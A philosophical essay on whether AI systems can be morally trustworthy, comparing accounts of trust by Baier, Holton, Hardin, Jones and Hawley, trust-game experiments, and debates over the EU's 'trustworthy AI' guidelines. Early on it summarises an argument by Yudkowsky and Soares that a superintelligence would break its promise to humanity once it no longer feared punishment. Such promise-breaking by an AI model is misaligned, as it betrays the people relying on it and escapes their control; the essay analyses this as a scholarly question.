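# Whether AI systems can be trustworthy, and whether moral trustworthiness is specific to humans

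## The claim and the terms it uses

Philosophers, AI researchers and regulators disagree about whether an AI system can be trustworthy. Regulators mostly treat trustworthiness as a set of properties that engineers can build in, such as safety, robustness and respect for privacy. Some philosophers reply that a machine could have all of these and still not be trustworthy, because only persons can be. Some researchers who worry about very capable AI expect it to betray people's trust once doing so is to its advantage.

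The philosophers' objection reached a wide public in April 2019. That month the European Commission presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by a 52-member expert group. Within days, one of the group's members, Thomas Metzinger, professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz, attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. Much of his complaint was political, as he thought the text was vague and too useful to industry. But he also called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". In a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that machines are not trustworthy and that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)".

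Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a different claim in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine people making a deal with a young AI. The people let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and in return it promises to devote a share of the universe's resources to a future that humanity would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the deal because they expect the superintelligence to have nothing like human honour and no practical reason to keep its promise.

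If only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, as Metzinger claims, then a chatbot that misleads its user is no more untrustworthy than a broken thermometer. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain that, for people on Metzinger's side, applying these terms to AI is a mistake like giving numbers a colour. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, however, is untrustworthy in the everyday sense, because it makes a promise and breaks it. So "untrustworthy by nature" can mean that a system is unable to honour or betray trust, or that it would betray it. In both cases, the system is not trustworthy.

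### Trust and reliance

Zanotti and colleagues follow the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in defining reliance as acting on the supposition that something will do a certain thing. People rely on seat belts, heating systems and each other in this sense. Trust is reliance plus a further attitude, and philosophers disagree about what that attitude is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* follows Annette Baier, who held in 1986 that failed reliance disappoints, while failed trust can amount to betrayal. A person whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but if a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother, she has a complaint against the friend that she could not have against the clock.

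A trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what they are trusted to do. Philosophers dispute whether it also matters why the person is willing. For moral trustworthiness, the property at issue here, the reason does matter. Moral trustworthiness is the disposition to do what others count on one to do, because they count on it or because one has committed to it, even when one would gain by not doing it. A debtor who repays only because he fears being sued may be very reliable, but he does not have this disposition.

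### The argument in four steps

One way to get from moral trustworthiness to a verdict on machines runs through cooperation:

1. Moral trustworthiness requires a capacity for cooperation that holds when defection pays, that is, when a partner would gain by taking the benefit and not doing its own share.
2. Only humans have this capacity.
3. Humans have it by biological inheritance, so nothing can acquire it by learning.
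4. Therefore AI systems are untrustworthy by nature.

These steps are my reconstruction. Neither Metzinger nor Yudkowsky and Soares set them out, but anyone who presents "only humans" as a finding about the world, and not just a rule for using a word, needs something like them. The best-known scientific support for step 2, the human-only premise, comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that humans are set apart by shared intentionality, the capacity to form joint goals and joint attention as a "we".

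Steps 1 and 2 show at most that no AI system is trustworthy now. The words "by nature" depend on step 3, which rules out the possibility that a machine might learn what humans inherit.

Three other routes reach much the same conclusion without the human-only premise:

- AI systems lack the motives, goodwill or capacity for responsibility that trustworthiness requires, a view that Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces through several AI ethicists.
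- People cannot verify an AI system's motives, so they cannot tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.
- A party that has become much stronger than its partner, and fears no punishment, has no reason to keep a bargain.

All three arguments would be just as strong if elephants turned out to be as trustworthy as people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the arguments from verification and from power, don't rely on the premise that only humans can be morally trustworthy. They allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, and they think two superintelligences that can read each other's minds could cooperate even in a single exchange where each is tempted to cheat.

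Not all of these arguments fully establish step 4, though. If nobody can verify an AI's motives, then nobody can know that it is trustworthy, but it could still be trustworthy. The lack of motives may also be true only of present systems. Zanotti and colleagues mention the possibility that future systems will have intentions and free will, but set it aside as conjecture.

### Weak and strong cooperation

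The human-only premise is about cooperation, which is a loose term. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) defines cooperation as two or more agents, each with its own goals, acting together for a common purpose or benefit. Kuipers distinguishes voluntary cooperation, which leaves each partner open to exploitation by the others, from coerced cooperation, in which a credible threat of punishment removes that risk.

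A slightly different distinction, between weak and strong cooperation, suits the argument better. Cooperation is weak when incentives sustain it, meaning that each partner gains by continuing or would suffer by stopping. For example, a supplier cooperates weakly if he delivers on time because next month's order depends on it. Cooperation is strong when the partners keep their word without such incentives. A supplier cooperates strongly if he sends a last delivery because he said he would, even though the customer has already paid, is about to emigrate, and has no way to complain to anyone.

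Standard game theory accounts only for the weak kind. According to *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, standard models predict that a self-interested player will honour trust when there is a prospect of playing again, but not otherwise.

The human-only premise is clearly false for weak cooperation. A cleaner fish eats the parasites off a larger fish, and both benefit without needing to be intelligent. Counterexamples are harder to establish for strong cooperation. When an animal helps a partner, a later payoff may well explain the help, and an observer has to rule that out before the case counts. So the premise may be true for strong cooperation, and only evidence can settle whether it is.

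"Cooperation" must therefore mean strong cooperation in both of the argument's first two steps. The fact that ants cooperate does not refute the argument. A defender also cannot establish it by showing that human trade and industry outdo anything in the animal world, since incentives might account for most of that.

The premise also concerns a capacity, which people often fail to use. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. Humans could still have a capacity for strong cooperation despite that record, but the premise can't mean that they reliably show it.

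### "Species-specific" and "culturally acquired"

Step 3 moves from "humans inherit it" to "nothing can learn it", as though a trait had to be either inherited or learned. A species-specific trait occurs in one species and develops in its normal members through their biological inheritance. Individuals learn a culturally acquired trait from other members of their society, so it can differ between societies with the same biology. Some traits are neither species-specific nor culturally acquired. Many mammals avoid steep drops by instinct, so this trait is inherited but not specific to one species. A trick that one animal works out alone is learned but not cultural.

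A trait can be partly inherited and partly learned. Human children inherit an ability to learn language that no other species seems to match, but they learn Finnish or Tamil from the people who talk to them. Promise-keeping might develop the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares note that promises appear on the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, while keeping deals with strangers and foreigners does not occur in every known culture. Kuipers also finds important similarities and striking variation in the ethics of different societies, and lists imitation and explicit teaching among the ways each generation passes on its ethics.

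The variation is good evidence that learning is part of the explanation. The similarities are harder to interpret because they could come from shared biology or from societies finding the same solutions to the same problems.

Knowing whether humans inherit or learn trustworthiness would not settle whether machines can have it. Bats inherit echolocation, but engineers built sonar, so a trait that one species inherits can sometimes be acquired in another way. If humans learn to keep promises, machines still might not be able to, because humans may rely on something inherited to learn it. A parrot raised among scrupulous people can learn to say "I promise" without learning to keep promises.

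### The trust game

To study strong cooperation in a laboratory, an experimenter has to remove the incentives and see how much cooperation remains. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) did this in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* with the investment game, which most researchers now call the trust game.

Two strangers play the game once, and neither learns who the other is. In the original version, each starts with $10. The sender decides how much of the $10 to give the responder, the experimenter triples that amount, and the responder decides how much of the tripled amount to return.

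For example, suppose the sender and the responder each start a round with 10 units. The sender passes 4 and keeps 6. The experimenter triples the 4 to 12, so the responder holds 22. The responder then returns 5, which leaves the sender with 11 and the responder with 17, both more than the 10 they started with.

| Round | Sender ends with | Responder ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent | 10 | 10 | 20 |
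| 4 sent, 5 returned | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| 4 sent, nothing returned | 6 | 22 | 28 |

In general, if the sender passes *s* and the responder returns *r*, the sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the responder with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. Every unit returned costs the responder exactly one unit. A responder who cares only about money therefore returns nothing, a sender who sees this coming sends nothing, and both stay at 10. (In versions that give only the sender a starting sum, the responder in the worked round ends with 7.)

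Berg and his colleagues designed the experiment to exclude the usual explanations for good behaviour. The players took part in a single anonymous round, so they had no reputation to protect, and they had no contract or means of punishment. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary that shares the paper's title, reports that 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and that the average was $5.16. Of the 28 responders whose sender gave more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the sender gave. On average, senders lost about 50 cents.

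Those participants were one group of Minnesota undergraduates, but other studies have found the same broad pattern. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, in which senders passed on half their money on average. *The determinants of trust* reports that in representative samples from six rich countries, senders gave 6 units out of 10 and responders returned 34% of what they had available.

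Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Profit can't explain why players return money in a single anonymous round, because doing so is never profitable, but other motives could, most obviously generosity. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes how James Cox tried to isolate generosity by comparing the normal game with a version in which the first player made no choice, so the second player had no trust to repay. Second players gave $4.94 on average in the normal game and $2.06 in the altered one. So about two fifths of the apparent trustworthiness may be generosity that a stranger would have received anyway, while the rest looks like a response to being trusted.

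The sender's choice is also a mixture. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people what chance of a good outcome they would need to take a risk. People wanted better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on a lottery with the same payoffs. This roughly fits Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment, but the finding is not secure. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning ran an experiment in which the chance of a good outcome was 46%, and 54.3% of participants trusted a person while only 28.6% took the equivalent gamble. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi point out that the two studies differed in how they asked the question and in what the other player got if the sender refused.

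Results also depend on what game the players think they are playing. Lee Cronk ran the trust game among Maasai participants and told half of them that it was an *osotua* game, after a local bond in which people give to those in real need. Transfers and returns were both lower in that half. The players were following a rule about when a gift is proper, but a reader who did not know the word would have attributed the difference to weaker trust.

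The largest gap in the standard game, for the question of moral trustworthiness, is that the responder has not promised anything. The sender gives money without being asked, the two will never meet, and a responder who keeps all of it breaks no promise. The game can show whether people repay a stranger's trust, but not whether they keep their word. Testing that requires a different design, such as the one in *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), which adds non-binding communication between the players.

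## What trustworthiness adds to reliability

Philosophers would disagree about whether a responder who keeps all the money in the trust game has shown herself untrustworthy. Some would ask whether she cared about the sender, others whether the sender was counting on her, and others whether she had a commitment to give money back. Annette Baier (1986), Richard Holton (1994), Russell Hardin (2002), Karen Jones (2012) and Katherine Hawley (2014 and 2019) developed accounts that have shaped this debate.

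All five add something to the simpler view that trustworthiness is just reliability. The sociologist Diego Gambetta wrote in 1988 that to call someone trustworthy is to say he is likely enough to do something useful to us, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with him. Jones argues against this in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated manuscript that appears to be a draft of her 2012 paper. People can be reliable out of fear, habit, vanity, self-interest or kindness. If all of them count as trustworthy, the word covers a group with nothing in common, and nobody could work out how to encourage the trait.

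A small example makes the accounts easier to compare. Nora promises to feed her neighbour Sam's cat while he is away for a long weekend. On Friday a friend offers her a free trip to the coast on the same days. Nora turns it down and feeds the cat, so she is reliable. On most of the accounts, whether she is also trustworthy depends on why she stayed.

### Goodwill and the feeling of betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier describes trust as letting someone look after a thing you value, with some discretion over how to do it. Sam leaves Nora to decide what to do if the cat stops eating. This exposes him to harm he may never notice, and he accepts the risk because he is confident of her goodwill. To be trustworthy, then, Nora must have goodwill towards Sam, though perhaps not much, and she must use her discretion competently and without malice.

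Baier contrasts trust with relying on someone's habits or fears. Kant's neighbours relied on his habits when they set their clocks by his routine, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. After someone poisons food in a shop, customers may rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners even though they no longer trust their fellow shoppers.

Trustworthiness requires judgement as well as goodwill. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kindly he means it. Baier also says she would accept no more promises from someone who kept a promise to help her move house when it meant leaving his suddenly ill mother alone. By the same reasoning, Nora could have left the cat to take a sick child to hospital and still been trustworthy, but a free trip to the coast does not justify leaving it.

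Holton's confidence trickster is the best-known objection to Baier. The trickster might count on a kind pensioner to lend money to a stranger in trouble. He relies on her goodwill but does not trust her, so trust must involve more than relying on goodwill. Baier could reply that the trickster puts nothing he values in the pensioner's care. In any case, the example challenges Baier's definition of trust, not her view of trustworthiness, since the pensioner may be trustworthy.

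Dutiful people are a harder case for goodwill accounts. Suppose Nora can't stand Sam and feeds the cat only because she said she would. Few people would call her untrustworthy. Jones defended a goodwill account in 1996 and dealt with such cases by stretching "goodwill" to cover honesty and conscientiousness. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she gives this up, because a word that covers every decent motive has become "a meaningless catch all". She points out that on a bad morning she can snarl at everyone and still come through for the people counting on her.

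Holton avoids the difficulty by looking at the person who trusts. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe*, he holds that Sam trusts Nora if he relies on her and is ready to feel betrayed if she fails him and grateful if she doesn't. Nora only has to be someone towards whom these reactions make sense, as they don't towards a clock. She doesn't have to feel anything in particular herself.

This is a condition on trust, and it bears only indirectly on trustworthiness. Jones argues that the two concepts are paired, because trust is the fitting response to trustworthiness as fear is to danger. If so, then on Holton's view a trustworthy person is someone whom others can fairly hold to account and who gives them no cause to feel betrayed. Nora is trustworthy in this sense, whatever her motive was.

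But people can be ready to feel betrayed when they have no right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example of Hawley's in which someone regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who is used to eating the leftovers might well feel betrayed on the day there are none, even though nobody had committed to feeding him. A defender of Holton can answer that only appropriate feelings of betrayal count, but must then explain what makes them appropriate. Hawley's explanation is that the other person had a commitment.

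### An interest in the other person's interests

On Hardin's account, Nora is trustworthy towards Sam about the cat if it is in her interest to act in his interest, usually because she wants the relationship to continue. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, because Nora's own interests have come to include those of Sam's interests that he is counting on her to serve. She may need him to water her tomatoes in August, for example. If his help is worth more to her than a weekend at the coast, she stays, and Hardin counts her as trustworthy. He does not require warmth or a readiness to feel betrayed.

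Hardin took the strongest counterexample to this account from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A merchant, Trifonov, and an army officer work together to profit privately from army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return what he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Jones concludes that Trifonov was never trustworthy, even while he was repaying the money. He kept track of what the officer expected only because meeting those expectations was profitable.

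Hardin can reply that Trifonov was trustworthy while the relationship had a future and stopped being so when it ended, as the officer should have expected. This reply is consistent, but it implies that trustworthiness ends when someone can gain by betraying trust, which is when people most need it. Anyone who accepts Hardin's account must also reject the first step of the four-step argument that AI systems are untrustworthy by nature, because trustworthiness on his account requires only weak cooperation, the kind that incentives sustain.

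### Being counted on and being committed

Jones's own definition is more exact than the others. B is trustworthy with respect to A, in some domain of interaction, if and only if B meets two conditions:

- B is competent in that domain.
- If A were counting on B there, B would take that fact as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on her to do.

You count on someone when you base your plans on an expectation about them and will be worse off if it turns out false. Sam is counting on Nora because he went away without making other arrangements. A compelling reason is one that other considerations don't easily outweigh, though an emergency might.

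To be trustworthy, Nora therefore has to treat Sam's dependence on her as a reason to act, but her motive for doing so doesn't matter. She may do it because she likes him, or because she is conscientious and would do the same for anyone. So a dutiful person who feels no goodwill can also be trustworthy.

Fear and self-interest can't play the same part. In Jones's test case, a frightened person pays close attention to what you expect of her, but only to avoid punishment. Once she believes you can't punish her, your dependence on her no longer affects what she does.

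One objection is that people count on others for things they have no right to expect. Jones describes a spy inside the command of a genocidal regime. The regime's officers count on him to help them, and the army fighting the regime counts on him to stop them, so he cannot be trustworthy towards both. Jones accepts this and concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue. Unlike honesty, which never requires a lie, being trustworthy towards one person may require letting another down.

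Jones's definition is harder to accept in a milder case. Suppose another neighbour goes on holiday and assumes, without asking, that Nora will feed his cat too. If she guesses this and goes to the coast anyway, the definition implies that she is not trustworthy towards him in this matter, although she never agreed to anything. Jones's concept of rich trustworthiness partly answers this problem. A richly trustworthy person lets others know what they can count on her for, and tells anyone who has counted on her without asking that he should not. But this only helps if Nora finds out in time that her neighbour is counting on her.

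Hawley avoids the problem by defining trust and distrust in terms of commitments. On her definitions, as set out in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (Tallant 2017), you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Hawley understands commitments very broadly. They can be implicit or explicit, trivial or weighty, welcome or unwelcome, and a person can acquire them just by having a certain role.

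Hawley holds that a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments. Simion and Kelp (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that this requires caution in making new commitments and diligence in keeping existing ones, and that the motive is irrelevant. Nora meets this standard because she did what she promised. If she had suspected beforehand that she would want to go away, the trustworthy thing would have been to turn Sam down.

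Without a commitment, the question of trustworthiness does not arise. Hawley imagines two armed strangers who meet in a Wild West desert, where everyone knows there are no rules. If one shoots the other, he shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness. A responder who keeps the money in the trust game may not be untrustworthy either, unless taking part commits her to something. Jones could still find her untrustworthy if the sender was counting on her.

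Simion and Kelp object that on Hawley's account someone could be trustworthy by never committing to anything. Hawley answers that roles and relationships commit people to taking on further commitments, so a friend who never agrees to help with anything has already failed to meet a commitment. This answer works for friends and colleagues but not for a hermit, who remains trustworthy on Hawley's account. That may not be a serious problem, since a hermit lets nobody down, but his trustworthiness is of no use to anyone.

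Tallant himself objects to Hawley's definition of distrust. Ethel is going on holiday, and her friends Alice and Alistair both offer to water her plants. She turns Alice down only because Alistair has been having a hard time and the job would get him out of the house. Ethel knows of Alice's promise and doesn't rely on it, so by that definition she distrusts Alice, when she plainly doesn't.

Tallant amends the definition by adding that Ethel must hold back because she doubts whether she can rely on Alice. He also says that Ethel can trust Alice without calling on her, if Ethel believes she could rely on her. Kelsall goes further and removes reliance from the definition of trust. Hawley might not need either change, because Ethel arguably releases Alice from her promise by declining the offer, and Alice then has no commitment that Ethel could trust or distrust her to meet.

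### Feeding the cat for fear of gossip

Now suppose that Nora feeds Sam's cat only because the neighbors would gossip if she didn't. The cat is fed just as well, but the accounts differ on whether Nora is trustworthy.

| Account | What the trustee needs | Is Nora trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Goodwill towards the truster | No |
| Holton | To be someone whom others can fairly resent | Yes, as far as the condition goes |
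| Hardin | An interest in serving the truster's interests | Yes |
| Jones | To treat the truster's dependence as a compelling reason | No |
| Hawley | To keep her commitments and take on none that she can't keep | Yes, if she also keeps her other commitments |

Baier discusses a very similar case, in which an old-fashioned husband has left the care of his children to his wife and comes to believe that only fear of punishment keeps her looking after them. His trust has then turned into "mere reliance on his threat advantage". Baier adds that he would be sensible to leave her no discretion, since she could use it to work against him without his noticing.

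Sam has the same problem on a smaller scale. The neighbours can punish Nora with gossip only for what they can see, so if the cat is ill and hiding under the bed, they won't know whether she looked for it. Baier doesn't insist on pure motives, however. If Nora has some goodwill as well as fear, Sam can still be said to trust her.

Jones's test gives the same verdict as Baier's. If the whole street went away for the weekend, Nora would go to the coast.

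Hawley disagrees, because Nora made a promise and kept it. But someone who keeps only the promises that others can check will probably break one eventually, and then she fails Hawley's condition too. Hawley and Jones really disagree about a Nora who never breaks a promise because she lives where gossip always catches promise-breakers. Hawley would call her trustworthy and Jones would not. Philosophers have not settled the matter. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists among the open questions whether a trustee's motive must come from realising that someone is trusting her.

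Jones's answer is the right one for moral trustworthiness. The two motives that qualify are being counted on and having made a commitment. The first comes from Jones. The second adapts an idea from Hawley, who does not treat commitment as a motive. Nora's fear of gossip is neither of these, so she is in the same position as the debtor who fears being sued.

### A company, a dog and a person with psychopathy

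None of the five conditions mentions being human. But the examples are nearly all about people, and Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, observe that philosophers have mostly described trust in terms of distinctly human emotions. A condition could exclude everything but humans either by requiring membership in the human species or by requiring a capacity that humans have. In the second case, anything else with that capacity would also meet the condition.

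A company can satisfy several of the accounts of trustworthiness. It has commitments because it signs contracts, and it has an interest in serving its customers because it benefits from repeat business. Tallant sees nothing odd in saying that an online shop is committed to delivering by Christmas if it has promised to.

Goodwill is harder to locate in a company. Baier counts firms and nations among the "artificial" persons that people can trust, but she doesn't explain where a firm's goodwill would be. It might belong to the staff, who change over time, or it might consist in rules that give customers' safety some weight against profit. Durán and Pozzi think the accounts can be extended to institutions without much difficulty. They suggest that the World Health Organization is trustworthy if it puts global public health first in its decisions. An institution can do that through its procedures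 without feeling anything, so their example fits Jones's account more easily than Baier's.

Hawley argued in 2017 that the distinction between trust and reliance, which is so important between individuals, does not carry over to groups. If she was right, calling a company untrustworthy adds nothing to calling it unreliable. The customers of a bank that hid its losses would probably object, though it may have been the directors, not the bank, who betrayed them.

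Goodwill is easier to attribute to a dog than to a company. A guide dog may be fond of its owner, and it uses some discretion when it refuses a command to step into traffic. If affection counts as goodwill, a dog can meet Baier's condition. Hawley's condition doesn't apply, because a dog can't decide which commitments to take on. It is unclear whether a dog meets Holton's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the power to betray as a condition of trustworthiness, and an owner whose dog bites him may feel betrayed without believing that the dog has betrayed him. A dog has an interest in keeping its owner's company, but to meet Hardin's condition it would also have to recognise what its owner expects.

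In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones explains why she thinks dogs cannot be trustworthy. Dogs anticipate what other dogs will do, and respond to signals that another dog means to attack, submit or play. A human can also take into account that someone else has made plans assuming she will act in a certain way. This requires a theory of mind, the ability to think about what others believe and intend. Without it, nobody could treat "he's counting on me" as a reason. Jones presents trustworthiness as a concept for relations between human beings because they have this capacity. An animal that had it could also be trustworthy, and only experiments can show whether any animal does.

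Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical signs are a lack of empathy and guilt and a readiness to manipulate others. A person with psychopathy would automatically meet a requirement to be human, but he might not meet the conditions for trustworthiness in these accounts. He fails Baier's condition if he has no goodwill. He can meet Hardin's as long as honesty serves his interests, and Hawley's if he keeps his commitments. People do feel betrayed by him, but whether that is fair depends on how responsible he is for what he does, which philosophers dispute.

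On Jones's account, it is less obvious whether a person with psychopathy can be trustworthy. She writes that openness to other people's dependence is "part of our common humanity", and she grounds it in the capacity for sympathy, so a person without sympathy lacks the usual basis for trustworthiness. But her definition doesn't mention sympathy, and a professional without it might still treat a client's dependence on him as a compelling reason to act because he has accepted the norms of his profession. Whether people with psychopathy can do this is an empirical question.

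Being human does not guarantee that a person meets Baier's condition of goodwill or Jones's condition of responding to being counted on, and neither condition requires being human. The claim that only humans can be trustworthy in these ways therefore needs evidence that nothing else has the relevant capacity.

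## Arguments that AI can be relied on but not trusted

The European Commission's guidelines, which Metzinger criticized in 2019, start from four principles: AI systems should respect human autonomy, prevent harm, be fair and be explicable. A system is explicable if people can find out what it is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. The guidelines derive seven requirements from these principles: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

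None of the seven is about whether a system means well or keeps its word. Ryan notes in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that the group knew people don't normally call machines trustworthy and chose to do so anyway. The group applied the word to the technology itself as well as to the organisations that build and use it. Critics mostly accept that people can trust the organisations, but they object to trusting the technology because they think machines lack something that trustworthiness requires.

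A thought experiment can show whether being human matters to these objections. Suppose a visitor from another planet, Oru, has no human ancestors and a body unlike any on Earth, but has whatever capacity the critic says machines lack. She promises to feed Sam's cat. If the critic accepts that Oru can be trustworthy, "only humans" is shorthand for beings with that capacity; otherwise, the objection depends on species.

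### "Only humans can be trustworthy"

Taken literally, Metzinger's argument is very short:

1. Only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.
2. Machines are not human.
3. Therefore machines can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

Oru fails this test whatever she is like. But Metzinger probably wouldn't hold to the literal version. In the next sentence of the text that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprints, he mentions "an untrustworthy corporation". He could say that a corporation consists of humans, but he would still need a reason for leaving out everyone else.

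Zanotti and colleagues reconstruct the argument with a reason in it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards those who trust it, or honours moral obligations to them.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Oru passes this version, which doesn't mention humans. "Cannot" is a little too strong, though, because the premises describe only present systems.

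One reply is to drop the requirement about motives. Zanotti and colleagues describe one such account, from Ferrario and colleagues' work on medical AI in 2020 and 2021. On this account, a physician first relies on a diagnostic system while checking its results, and each result changes her beliefs about how well it works. She trusts the system once she stops checking and continues to rely on it. Metzinger's side can answer that this is still only reliance, since people also stop checking whether their clocks are accurate.

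Neither side seems able to win this argument. Zanotti and colleagues explain that philosophers disagree about both what "trust" means and which relationships are examples of it. So nobody can refute a definition with a counterexample, because the other side won't accept the counterexample. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which came out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, gives a similar explanation for why policymakers still lack an agreed definition of "trustworthy AI". People with four different worldviews use the phrase, and each group interprets it differently.

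Zanotti and colleagues try to resolve the stalemate by asking what purpose the phrase "trustworthy AI" serves. Systems that detect skin cancer match or beat doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, can contribute to too harsh a sentence if it overestimates the risk. "Reliable" describes a system's accuracy, but not whether it is fair or whether anyone supervises it. Zanotti and colleagues therefore use "trustworthy AI" for reliable systems that also have these ethical features.

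They distinguish this notion from trust between persons, though in both cases someone is vulnerable, can't be sure of the outcome, and wants some assurance beyond a good track record. If a colleague holds a rickety ladder for you, part of your assurance comes from her moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and human oversight have to provide that assurance.

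This is a good defence of the European Union's vocabulary, but it gives no reason to think that machines can be trustworthy in the way people are, which was Metzinger's concern. A fair and transparent credit-scoring program could meet all seven requirements without ever being moved to act by the fact that someone was counting on it.

### No feelings and no responsibility

Ryan gives the most detailed version of the objection. He says that when A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, and is vulnerable to what B does. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and thinks B is acting either from goodwill or from a commitment to their relationship. AI meets the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not the other two:

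1. To trust something, and not just rely on it, people must be able to see it as capable of betraying them and as acting from goodwill or commitment.
2. Acting from goodwill requires feelings, and AI systems have none.
3. Acting from commitment requires being responsible for what one does, and AI systems are not responsible.
4. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Ryan illustrates why motive matters with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. He is reliable for the wrong reason, like the Nora who fears gossip.

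Ryan also discusses a case Herman Tavani imagined, in which Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital and their robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, since its program left it no alternative. Ryan says it would be unfair because only full moral agents can betray anyone.

If Oru had feelings and was responsible for her actions, Ryan would have no grounds for excluding her. He writes about "fellow human beings", but his reason for trusting them is that they are full moral agents, so he doesn't need the premise that only humans can be trusted. Dogs don't qualify on his account, and he lists a dog that tears up a couch alongside a broken computer and an out-of-order lift. Since dogs have feelings, their lack of moral agency must be what rules them out.

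Ryan's argument depends mostly on responsibility, and the premise about feelings matters less than it seems to. Ryan accepts commitment as an alternative to goodwill, so a person who acts from duty could be trusted even by someone she dislikes.

Part of Ryan's argument about responsibility concerns the consequences of calling AI systems trustworthy. He argues that the companies behind them might then escape blame. A carmaker, for example, could deny responsibility for a crash by saying that the car had made its own decision. This is a good reason to hold carmakers responsible, but it doesn't prove that a machine could never be responsible as well. When a bank clerk defrauds a customer, the customer can blame both the clerk and the bank.

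### Obligations that come with a function

Simion and Kelp think requirements like goodwill are too anthropocentric. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether the car has a will or a character. In their view, being trustworthy means having a strong enough disposition to meet one's obligations, and the context determines how strong is enough and which obligations matter. For example, a trustworthy babysitter feeds the children but needn't be able to diagnose their illnesses.

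An AI system gets its obligations from its functions, which can be of two kinds. A design function is what the maker intended the thing to do. An etiological function is what earlier things of the same kind did that benefited someone and helps explain why such things still exist. Hearts have the etiological function of pumping blood, although nobody designed them. Cutting is both the design function and the etiological function of knives.

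Simion and Kelp's main example is an AI system for diagnosing cancer whose designer left out the ability to recognise simple tumours. The system works as planned, so it fulfils its design function. But cancer-detecting systems continue to exist because they find tumours, so this one fails in its etiological function. Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function when the two conflict, so they consider the system less trustworthy than an ordinary one that finds simple tumours.

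The account also gives a reason for the items on lists like the European one, and for applying them differently to different systems. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to explain as much to patients, since most would understand little of the explanation.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds Simion and Kelp's account promising for cancer diagnosis, where the system's function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it extends straightforwardly to systems with other kinds of function. Recommendation systems are an awkward case. Suppose a video site retains its recommender because it keeps people watching. If that is the recommender's etiological function, it meets its obligations even when it keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning.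 Simion and Kelp could say that only benefits to viewers count, but they would need to explain why benefits to the company don't.

Using this account against Ryan faces a more basic difficulty. The obligations he has in mind are owed to someone, who has a complaint against whoever fails to meet them. A patient with a failing heart has no complaint against the heart, even though it fails to meet the norms for hearts. Simion and Kelp describe a sense in which a machine can do what it ought to do, but a machine could be trustworthy in their sense without caring whether anyone counts on it. The same would be true of Nora if she fed the cat only because she feared gossip.

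### Trusting the people around the system

If machines can't be responsible, perhaps people should trust the humans behind them, as Ryan recommends. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argue instead that people can trust a mixed network of humans and machines. Someone who bids in an eBay auction, for example, depends on software as well as technical staff, financial advisers and developers, and may not know who or what does which job. Ryan replies that the bidder trusts the company, or the people who work there, and only relies on the website.

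Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, take a position between these two. They extend the word "trust" to technical artefacts by analogy, but treat trustworthiness as a property of a network of relations in which humans still play a fundamental role, not of the artefact alone.

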